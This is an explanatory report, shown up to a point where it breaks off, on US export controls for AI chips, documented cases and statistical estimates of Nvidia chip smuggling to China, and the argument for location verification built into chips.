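# AI chip smuggling to China as an argument for and against US export controls

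## What US chip controls forbid and what counts as diversion

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale of its most capable artificial intelligence chips to China. Under these rules, a seller needs a government licence before sending certain goods to certain places or buyers. Most of the chips in dispute come from Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the market for AI processors. From 2024 on, press reports and criminal cases showed restricted Nvidia chips reaching China anyway. Some people in Washington took this as a reason for stricter enforcement, and others as a reason to sell China more chips.

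On 17 May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). Four days later, he called the US export controls "a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*).

Both remarks can be true, but only if the controls failed for some reason other than leaks. If no chips leak, the controls do keep American chips out, and the damage must come from somewhere else. Huang thinks it comes from the push the controls gave to Chinese chipmakers. Someone who believes that chips leak in bulk could also call the controls a failure, because they don't keep the chips out. A third person could look at the same leak and ask for more inspectors. Judging what diversion proves about the controls requires knowing first which chips the rules cover and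 which movements of those chips break them.

### Why the number of chips matters

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Most accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), and people in the industry still call them GPUs. The controls mainly cover data-centre accelerators, which combine parallel processing with fast access to memory and circuits designed for AI. They do not restrict most gaming cards.

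Training a large AI model means repeating that arithmetic an enormous number of times, so developers split the job among thousands of accelerators wired together. They need more accelerators to run the finished model for users. A laboratory with a few smuggled chips can run experiments, but it cannot train a leading model on them. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told the news site Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). Proof that some chips were smuggled is therefore of little use without an estimate of how many.

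The official reasons for the controls are military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the regime, lists Chinese uses of advanced computing that run from battlefield planning and autonomous weapons to nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, along with mass surveillance. Other sources describe a broader goal. Axios (2025) wrote that the curbs were meant to slow China's progress on AI. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as aiming to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, including civilian ones. A policy could slow China's AI companies without doing much to its weapons laboratories, which need fewer chips and can get them first. People who call the controls a success or a failure often do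 not say which goal they mean.

### The rules up to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 it created a control category for high-performance chips and another for computers that contain them. From then on, a seller needed a licence to export these chips or computers to China, re-export them there from a third country, or transfer them between parties inside China.

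BIS also claimed authority over certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the United States would have missed much of the trade. The same rule also restricted the machinery China would need to make advanced chips itself.

Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that fell outside the rule, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened it. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to countries that the US already watched for reasons of national security, missile technology or an arms embargo, except for some close partners. BIS cited the risk that chips would be diverted from those countries to China. The new rule also required a licence for a sale anywhere in the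 world if the seller knew that the chips were going to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in China. Without this requirement, a Chinese cloud company could have built its data centre abroad and trained its models there.

The 2023 list of countries left out Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added them, along with Brazil, only in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. For most of the period of known smuggling, a dealer could ship Nvidia's best chips to a Malaysian buyer without a licence, as long as the dealer did not know that a prohibited user was behind the order.

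The Biden administration tried to close that gap in its last days with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with China shut out entirely, according to Reuters' *US Blocks on AI Chip Shipment to China Total Failure* (2025). It was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce it, so the worldwide licence requirement had no practical effect.

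The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the same week, covered foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and the firms that package the finished chips. They now had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise or the designer had approved status, so a designer's word that its chip was for something harmless was no longer enough.

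### Bans, licences and free sales

Exporters need a licence to sell the best US AI chips to China, and BIS's policy is to refuse it, which it calls a presumption of denial. News reports often call this combination a "ban". The same licence requirement can come with a milder policy, under which exporters may get licences.

| Legal position | What the seller faces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required, presumption of denial | Must apply and should expect refusal; in practice a ban | Nvidia's top chips to China from October 2022 |
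| Licence required, case-by-case review | Must apply and meet conditions | Certain chips to China from January 2026 |
| Licence required, presumption of approval | Must apply and should expect consent | Most of the countries added in October 2023, if the buyer has no Chinese parent |
| No licence required | May ship, unless the seller knows of a prohibited use or user | Top chips to Malaysia before November 2026; the H20 to China before April 2025 |

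Whether a chip needs an export licence can change quickly. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within the US limits, and sold it there without a licence until April 2025, when the government told the company that it needed one. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge that spring, largely for stock it could no longer count on selling.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also make a chip easier to export without taking it off the control list. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register text include a volume cap, under which a company may ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it ships to US customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

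Washington cleared Nvidia's H200, an older top model, for sale to approved Chinese firms. But by June 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was telling shareholders that the licences had brought in no revenue and that the company did not know whether China would let the chips in (The Next Web, 2026).

### Four ways to get computing power

Chinese companies can buy chips made in China, import American chips lawfully, acquire diverted ones, or rent computing time on chips abroad. The most common mistake in arguments over export controls is counting one of these as another.

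**Domestic chips** come from Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics group that leads China's effort, and from smaller designers such as Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads. American chip controls do not directly restrict this supply, though the controls on manufacturing equipment are meant to limit it. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. Those chips would not fit neatly into the domestic category, because Huawei designed them but they were made in Taiwan and obtained illicitly.

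**Licensed imports** are American chips that enter China with BIS's approval. Chips that never needed a licence, like the early H20s, belong in the same category because their sale was also lawful. The same CSIS paper cites an estimate that over a million downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through "gray markets". Since Nvidia downgraded its chips to sell them openly in China, that figure probably includes many lawful sales, so it is a poor measure of smuggling.

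**Diverted chips** are controlled chips that have gone to an unauthorised place or user. Smuggling is deliberate diversion. Grunewald says it usually starts with a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, that has imported the GPUs legally.

Suppose in 2024 a server manufacturer sells a few hundred accelerators to a hosting company in Malaysia. The buyer appears to be locally owned, the sale needs no licence, and every document is truthful. Weeks later the hosting company resells the machines, and the new owner ships them to a data centre in China. That shipment needed a US licence and had none, so the chips have been diverted, even though the first sale was lawful. Whether the manufacturer broke the law depends largely on what it knew.

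A transfer can require a licence even if the chips never leave Malaysia. Under the 2023 rule, the hosting company needs one to hand the chips to the local subsidiary of a Chinese group if it knows who the parent is. A location check would not detect this transfer, because the chips would still be where they are supposed to be.

The last route is **remote access**, in which the Malaysian company would keep its machines and rent them over the internet to a laboratory in Beijing. The laboratory would get much the same computing power as from smuggled chips, but no hardware would be transferred. Until November 2026, no general licence requirement covered such a rental. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to it.

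The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a seller knows that chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. A data centre that later starts serving such customers with chips it already owns also needs a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. The legal position of earlier rentals is not fully settled, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". Still, it is a mistake to count computing rented in 2024 or 2025 as smuggled chips, because the law treated the two differently at the time.

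### Who makes and enforces the policy

BIS writes the rules, decides on licences with other departments and investigates violations. Transformer and CSIS both describe its staff as far too small for the job. BIS can refuse a licence or put a company on its Entity List, which imposes extra licence requirements on that company. The Justice Department brings the criminal cases. For example, BIS opened the investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that rents out computing power, and checked sites. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal probe.

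The White House decides how hard BIS should press, and sometimes rather more than that. In an unusual sentence, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the November 2026 rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which wrote it and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's prescribed term for AI.)

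Congress can write controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to trade away. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification, a way to check that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* presented the bill as a challenge to Huang to prove his "no evidence" claim. Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House.

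Nvidia has the most obvious commercial stake. China, including Hong Kong, supplied about 9 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2026, down from 13 percent the year before. Nvidia is also best placed to know where its chips go, since it chooses its distributors and can stop supplying a customer. Huawei stands to gain whenever Nvidia cannot sell in China. Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, said the controls had helped Nvidia's rivals, led by Huawei, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang condemns US chip curbs on China*.

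The Chinese government subsidises domestic chipmakers and can discourage or block imports that the US has allowed. In July 2025, weeks after the Trump administration had reopened sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in that chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors.

### Two readings of the same leak

Supporters of stronger enforcement argue that chips are smuggled because Chinese developers badly want hardware they cannot get at home in sufficient quality or quantity, and that this makes the controls worth keeping. They want to stop the smuggling with more investigators, tighter rules for intermediaries and, in some proposals, verification built into the chips.

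Supporters of loosening the controls argue that they do not hold China back, because Chinese developers find other chips and Chinese chipmakers grow by meeting demand that Nvidia can no longer serve. They conclude that the United States should sell more chips to China, to keep Chinese developers on American technology and the revenue with American companies.

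## The diversion cases known by the end of 2025 and their scale

By December 2025, supporters and opponents of export controls could both cite newspaper investigations, a fraud case in Singapore, three sets of US criminal charges and one widely quoted statistical estimate, but neither side had a count of smuggled chips. The largest numbers came from brokers who spoke to reporters, and the best-documented case was fairly small.

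### The press investigations of 2024

Bulk smuggling seems to have begun after October 2023, when BIS cut off the A800 and H800, the weakened chips that Nvidia had been selling in China. That month the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that the number of controlled chips reaching China that year would be in the hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands (CNAS 2023). The policy analyst Gregory Allen later testified to a House committee that, by early 2024, industry sources were telling him about large operations smuggling H100s.

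Nvidia launched the H100, its best AI chip at the time, after the first controls took effect, so Chinese buyers could not have stocked up beforehand, as they could with the older A100. An H100 in China is therefore much stronger evidence of smuggling than an A100.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors selling restricted chips online and spoke to 25 of them, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Many sellers had dozens of chips to sell each month. The New York Times found a similar market in August. One vendor told its reporter that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of about 2,000 chips, worth $103 million.

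The Information, a technology news site, interviewed people from eight smuggling networks. According to Allen, each network gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a later CNAS paper, recounts one deal. A company in eastern China placed a $120 million order for about 2,400 H100s with a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. Because the order was big enough to trigger a mandatory Nvidia inspection, the broker also rented space in a local data centre where Nvidia's staff could see the chips. Some weeks later the chips left for China.

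In December 2024, The Information reported that smugglers who heard of an upcoming inspection also copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put those numbers on other machines.

Brokers may exaggerate, and most of these spoke anonymously. But four news outlets independently found much the same trade, and The Information's reporters also reviewed procurement documents, so boasting is unlikely to explain all of it. The total scale of the trade remains unclear because each article describes only a handful of deals.

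### Singapore and DeepSeek

On 27 February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over purchases of servers. Two of them ran Aperia, a cloud company, and the third, Li Ming, controlled a firm called Luxuriate Your Life. According to the court report *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (Devaraj, 2025), prosecutors believed the Aperia case involved about $250 million and Li's $140 million. People often cite the combined $390 million as if it were a single shipment.

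The charges concern what the men told their American suppliers about who would use the servers, so prosecutors could win without proving that any chips reached China. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025), the minister said that the servers went from Singapore to Malaysia and that he did not know for certain whether they went further. He also did not know how many there were, and said only that they "may contain Nvidia chips".

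Prosecutors have since charged a fourth person and four companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). They now allege false statements to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025, and police have barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. Lawyers for Aperia's former chief executive and the charged companies told reporters that their clients would contest every charge (Singapore Law Watch, July 2026).

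Singaporean media linked the case to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose AI model had alarmed American investors in January 2025. American officials were already investigating whether DeepSeek used banned chips, according to The Star's *Three charged with fraud that media linked to Nvidia chips* (2025). Nvidia said it had no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore.

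In April 2025 the House select committee on China reported that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips whose export to China was by then restricted. This does not show that anyone smuggled the chips, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy some of these models before the restrictions took effect. DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 on H800s, according to Grunewald and Fist, and Chinese companies could lawfully import those until October 2023. They could buy H20s until April 2025. A firmer allegation came only in early 2026, when a Trump administration official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which it had never been allowed to buy.

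### A billion dollars in three months

The highest figure of 2025 came from the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, published in July. It covered roughly the three months from April when Washington had stopped sales of the H20, so Chinese buyers who had relied on buying that chip legally needed another source.

The most sought-after product was the B200, a Blackwell chip. Sellers advertised it openly on Chinese social media, along with H100s and H200s, since Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that are under US export controls. "It's like a seafood market," one distributor told the paper. "There's no shortage." One reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of the total.

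Epoch AI converts the billion dollars into about 24,000 chips, assuming a little over half were B200s. That is ten times the largest order The Information traced in detail. The newspaper saw many servers with Super Micro's logo, and some of these could be the same machines that American prosecutors described in March 2026, when they charged people associated with that company, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

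### The American prosecutions

The Justice Department announced three cases in the second half of 2025. Prosecutors need to name shipments and dates, so these cases are more detailed than the press reports and involve much smaller numbers.

In August 2025 the Department of Justice announced charges against two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles. Its *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* describes at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Investigators noticed that the supposed customers there never paid ALX, but companies in Hong Kong and China did, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. Prosecutors valued the chips at tens of millions of dollars but did not say how many there were.

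The November case involved Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property deal. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people used it to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments containing 400 A100s got through. Agents stopped two more, which held ten H100 supercomputers and 50 separate H200s.

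Operation Gatekeeper, announced on 8 December 2025, was larger. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October and that he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, were in custody. Both have pleaded not guilty.

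The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court papers. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo and told the company that the first batch was for an American user. That batch was 60 baseboards, circuit boards that carry up to eight chips each. A courier flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong without trouble.

BIS agents detained the second order's first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. The government therefore already had evidence of diversion when Jensen Huang said in May that there was none, but the case was still secret. Hsu switched to warehouses around New York. Investigators allege that Gong had workers there cover Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN" and ship the goods to Canada as "adapters".

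In May, after a tip, BIS quietly removed chips from a New Jersey warehouse. The smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips and wired a $1 million ransom to an account that was in fact the government's. When they arrived with three lorries to collect the chips, agents detained them all.

The $160 million figure probably overstates the value of the chips that reached China. Epoch AI reports, based on the plea agreement, that 1,776 chips are believed to have arrived, about a quarter of what Hsu ordered. They would be worth around $40 million at $22,500 each, the price he paid for the first batch.

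Here are the cases together. Where the chip count is Epoch AI's conversion from a dollar value, the table marks it as an estimate.

| Made public | Chips or value | Route | Legal status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Over 70 distributors, many with dozens of chips a month | Overseas suppliers to Chinese resellers | Reported | Wall Street Journal, via Epoch AI |
| August 2024 | One order of about 2,000 chips, $103 million | Overseas front companies | Reported | New York Times, via Grunewald and Fist |
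| August 2024 | One order of about 2,400 H100s, $120 million | Shell company and data centre in Malaysia | Reported | The Information, via Grunewald and Fist |
| By June 2025 | One sale of 4,800 chips, $230 million | Not stated | Reported | Press reports, via Epoch AI |
| February 2025 | Aperia: $250 million (estimate: 10,000 chips) | US suppliers to Singapore to Malaysia; final destination unproven | Charged; defence contests | Devaraj; Singapore Police Force |
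| February 2025 | Li Ming: $140 million (estimate: 5,600 chips) | Supplied to Singapore, then Malaysia; final destination unproven | Charged | Devaraj; Singapore Police Force |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek: tens of thousands of chips restricted by that date, some lawfully bought | Not established | Alleged | House select committee on China |
| July 2025 | Over $1 billion in three months (estimate: 24,000 chips) | Chinese resellers; origin mostly unknown | Reported | Financial Times |
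| August 2025 | ALX Solutions: tens of millions of dollars (estimate: 1,600 chips) | California to Singapore and Malaysia to China | Charged | Department of Justice |
| November 2025 | Janford Realtor: 400 A100s exported; two more shipments stopped | Florida via Malaysia and Thailand | Charged | Department of Justice |
| December 2025 | Gatekeeper: over 7,000 chips ordered, 1,776 believed to have arrived | US via Singapore and Hong Kong; later via Canada | Hsu and his company admitted guilt; two men charged | Department of Justice; The Wire China |

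Even Hsu's order of 7,000 chips was small compared with the hundreds of thousands that a leading AI company needs to train its models. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres out of smuggled parts was "a nonstarter". Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, agreed that schemes of this size probably can't supply frontier developers, but thought they could still serve research institutes or military users, who run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia answers that China's armed forces have more than enough domestic chips.

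### How CNAS reached 140,000

Most of the argument in 2025 relied on a single estimate, by Grunewald and Fist, that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. They wrote that the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

They used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out the total, and repeats this many times to see how widely the totals spread. Their main model imagines many small dealers who buy through shell companies, and it has two inputs:

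$$\text{chips per year} = \text{vendors} \times \text{chips per vendor per month} \times 12$$

They based the number of vendors on the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70, which matched their own search of Chinese websites. Allowing for half or double that number gave a 90 percent range of 38 to 150. For monthly sales per vendor, they used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips.

The natural midpoint of a range this lopsided is the geometric mean, the square root of the low end times the high end. That gives about 75 vendors each selling 130 chips a month, or roughly 118,000 chips a year, so these two inputs alone nearly produce the published median.

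The uncertainty in this estimate comes mostly from how many chips each vendor sells, and much less from the number of vendors. If 75 vendors each sell 17 chips a month, the total is about 15,000 a year. If they each sell 1,000 a month, it is 900,000.

The evidence on sales per vendor is also thin. The average across the press reports was around 200 chips a year, which Grunewald and Fist used as the bottom of their range. They extended the range upward because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Whether that is reasonable depends on which vendors reporters tend to find. The typical vendor sells far less than the articles suggest if big deals attract journalists, but the articles miss the largest volumes if the most professional smugglers never speak to journalists. Grunewald and Fist raise both possibilities and have no way to tell which is right.

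A second model covers cloud companies that serve as fronts. It assumes one to ten such companies in South and Southeast Asia, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them, which gives a range of 4,000 to nearly a million chips a year. Grunewald and Fist thought it 75 percent likely that only the small-dealer route was in use in 2024, 20 percent likely that both routes were, and 5 percent likely that the whole framework was wrong. They also warned that they had modelled how smuggling could succeed more than how it could fail, which would push the estimate up.

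The paper checks its estimate against a search of three Chinese platforms in late 2024, which found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives just under 100,000 chips. The agreement between the two figures is weak support for the estimate, because only some sellers on one of the platforms stated their stock and some of the listings are probably fakes. The paper treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

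The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants stronger enforcement, says on its campaign page that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion went to China in 2024. The page omits the estimate's caveats and gives no range. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is 17,000 to 772,000 chips, so the top is about 45 times the bottom.

### Newer estimates

Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS work to 2025. Epoch AI then published a fresh estimate in April 2026 and compared all three, by number of chips:

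| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| Zakaria | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

Epoch AI also counts in "H100-equivalents", which weight each chip by how much arithmetic it can do. An A100 is worth about a third of an H100, and a B200 more than two. Epoch AI's central estimate for the two years is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of all China's AI computing power. The combined figure for CNAS and ChinaTalk is 452,000. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents than in chips because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were recent models.

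Unlike the CNAS method, its method works from both ends of the trade. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of vendors by the volume per vendor, much as Grunewald and Fist did. On the export side, it starts with every publicly alleged diversion in 2024 and 2025, discounts for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and then scales up to account for undetected smuggling.

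The estimated total depends mostly on the assumed detection rate. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the listed cases reached China. If reporters and investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, the true total is below 190,000. If they detect 25 percent, it is 600,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI uses 25 percent as its central value. It has no chip-smuggling data from which to derive this figure, so it relies on studies of other crimes, mainly tax evasion and corporate fraud.

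Most of the chips on the list also come from just two cases, Megaspeed and Super Micro, which account for about 130,000 of the roughly 157,000. If Epoch AI had run the export side of its model in early 2025, before either case was public, its estimate would have been far smaller, with nothing in the data to show that it was too low.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Zakaria built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers from the same paper. Customs data offer a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy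 around 100,000 chips. Trade statistics can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap that large on a known smuggling route makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

### How much the courts have established

The firmest number in any of these cases is the 1,776 chips from Hsu's plea agreement. Set against Epoch AI's central estimate for the two years:

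$$\frac{1{,}776}{466{,}000} \approx 0.4\%$$

The share is only 0.8 percent even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, 211,000 chips. Adding the chips in the ALX and Janford charges, which prosecutors had yet to prove, brings the total to about 3,800, or 0.8 percent of the central estimate. If the Singapore servers all went to China, the total rises to about 19,400 chips, or 4 percent of that estimate.

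At the end of 2025, a sceptic could truthfully say that courts had established almost nothing on the scale the estimates implied. Someone who believed the estimates could reply that weak enforcement would produce the same result. The ratio of proven to estimated smuggling is compatible with both views. It can't show how much smuggling is detected, because the estimated total is a statistical guess.

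### Why more prosecutions do not mean more smuggling

The Justice Department announced three chip cases over five months in 2025. This does not necessarily mean that smuggling was growing or that the government was getting better at catching it.

Court records show only how many smuggled chips investigators found, which depends on both the number smuggled and the share detected, so the records alone can't show whether smuggling rose or fell. Suppose investigators found 2,000 chips one year and 4,000 the next. Smuggling could have doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 chips while detection held at 5 percent, or stayed at 40,000 while detection rose from 5 to 10 percent. It could also have halved from 80,000 to 40,000 if detection rose from 2.5 to 10 percent.

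Charges can come years after smuggling begins. ALX's alleged exports began in October 2022 and Janford's conspiracy in September 2023, but charges in both cases came only in 2025. The Super Micro scheme began around October 2023 and led to charges in March 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The wave of cases in 2025 therefore partly reflects smuggling from one to three years earlier, and known cases understate smuggling in the most recent year.

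Luck also plays a large part in which cases come to light. An anonymous tip started the Singapore investigation, and another led agents to the New Jersey warehouse. BIS had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, as Grunewald and Fist point out, and an enforcement budget of $55 million, less than the likely profits from three of the smuggling deals reported in the press. Staff had also been leaving the bureau since the start of 2025, according to The Wire China. Its ability to find smugglers may have been falling in the same year that its older investigations reached court.

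The American cases are also unrepresentative. All three involved defendants living in the United States, where agents can search offices and make arrests, while most accounts place most of the trade in Southeast Asia. Heim asked about Gatekeeper, "How many more like them are there?" CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* finds that evasion is probably more widespread than people suspect, because smugglers combine several tactics and observers underestimate the combined effect.

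Black-market prices would be a better guide to the trend. Smuggled chips should cost more and take longer to arrive if enforcement is starting to work, and should get cheaper if leakage is growing faster than demand. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, while Epoch AI thinks they resold for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Because the sources disagree this much about a single period, nobody could tell whether prices were rising or falling.

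## The case that leaks call for enforcement built into chips

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, nine days before Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced a House version a week after Cotton's bill, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). They included its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican; John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China; and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed chips as a physicist before entering politics.

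The argument for the bill has five steps:

1. Chinese developers pay a premium for smuggled American chips, so the controls must be keeping them short of computing power. FDD Action, in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), argues along these lines that China steals chips because it is behind. FDD Action is a foreign-policy advocacy group.
2. Smuggling gives back part of what the controls take away. Cotton, Huizenga, Foster and Moolenaar all hold this.
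3. BIS is too small to find diverted chips by sending people to look for them. FDD Action holds this, and so does Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, who co-wrote the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips.
4. A technical check would cost less than inspectors. Foster told Reuters that much of the technology is already in Nvidia's chips, and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, calls such checks low-cost and feasible.
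5. Congress should therefore require one. The bill's sponsors draw this conclusion, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* makes the same case from the conservative side.

### Whether smuggling shows that the controls bind

A high price for smuggled chips would be the most direct sign that China is short of them. Grunewald and Fist found almost no premium in 2024, but Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to double the manufacturer's. Two of the orders that reporters traced that year came to about $50,000 a chip, more than double the $22,500 that Alan Hao Hsu paid Lenovo. However, the $50,000 may cover whole servers, while Hsu bought bare boards.

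A small premium would weaken the case for Cotton's side. It could mean that Chinese developers have good enough alternatives and won't pay more, or that smugglers bring in so many chips that the controls hardly raise the price. The argument holds only if smuggling is large enough to matter but still leaves China short of chips. Both could be true, since smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power on Epoch AI's central estimate, and Chinese developers could still have wanted far more.

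FDD Action offers better evidence than prices, citing Chinese technology founders who say that a lack of computing power holds them back more than a lack of money or engineers. It also cites Chris McGuire, a former US official, who estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. McGuire compares individual chips, so his figures leave out how many chips each country can make. The founders' complaint is about total computing power, which the controls are meant to limit.

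Cotton and Huizenga made their case about the damage from smuggling in a March 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, 2026). They quoted Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as saying that the smuggling his agency catches may be "just the tip of the iceberg". Kessler's view carries some weight because he sees intelligence that outsiders don't, but as the head of an enforcement agency he also has reason to stress how much work is left.

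Cotton and Huizenga were less careful about individual cases in their letter. They wrote that the men charged in Singapore had falsified papers to hide that Nvidia chips were going to China, but Singapore's minister had said that he did not know for certain whether the servers went beyond Malaysia.

### What BIS can check by hand

BIS had a $55 million enforcement budget and a single officer for a territory that includes Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Most of the known smuggling routes ran through those countries.

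More officers would help, but smugglers have also learned to fool inspectors, as did the broker who rented a Malaysian data centre for Nvidia's inspection. In the Super Micro case, according to Cotton and Huizenga's letter, the accused built dummy servers, used hair dryers to remove the labels from the real ones, and stuck those labels on the dummies for auditors to find. Inspectors therefore cannot confirm where a server is by checking its label.

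BIS also lacks information about where to look. Fist told Reuters, in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), that the agency "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they have gone overseas. A location check would separate the exported chips that are very likely where they should be from those that inspectors should visit.

CSIS agrees about the problem but prefers a different solution. It wants more BIS staff, attachés in hubs such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, better supply chain analysis, and closer work with foreign customs services. These measures are compatible with a location check. The disagreement is over whether Congress should wait for BIS to grow before imposing requirements on the chips.

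### How a timed signal places a chip

Satellite navigation is little use here because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer explains. Most supporters of location verification instead favour timing a message, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge, such as a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
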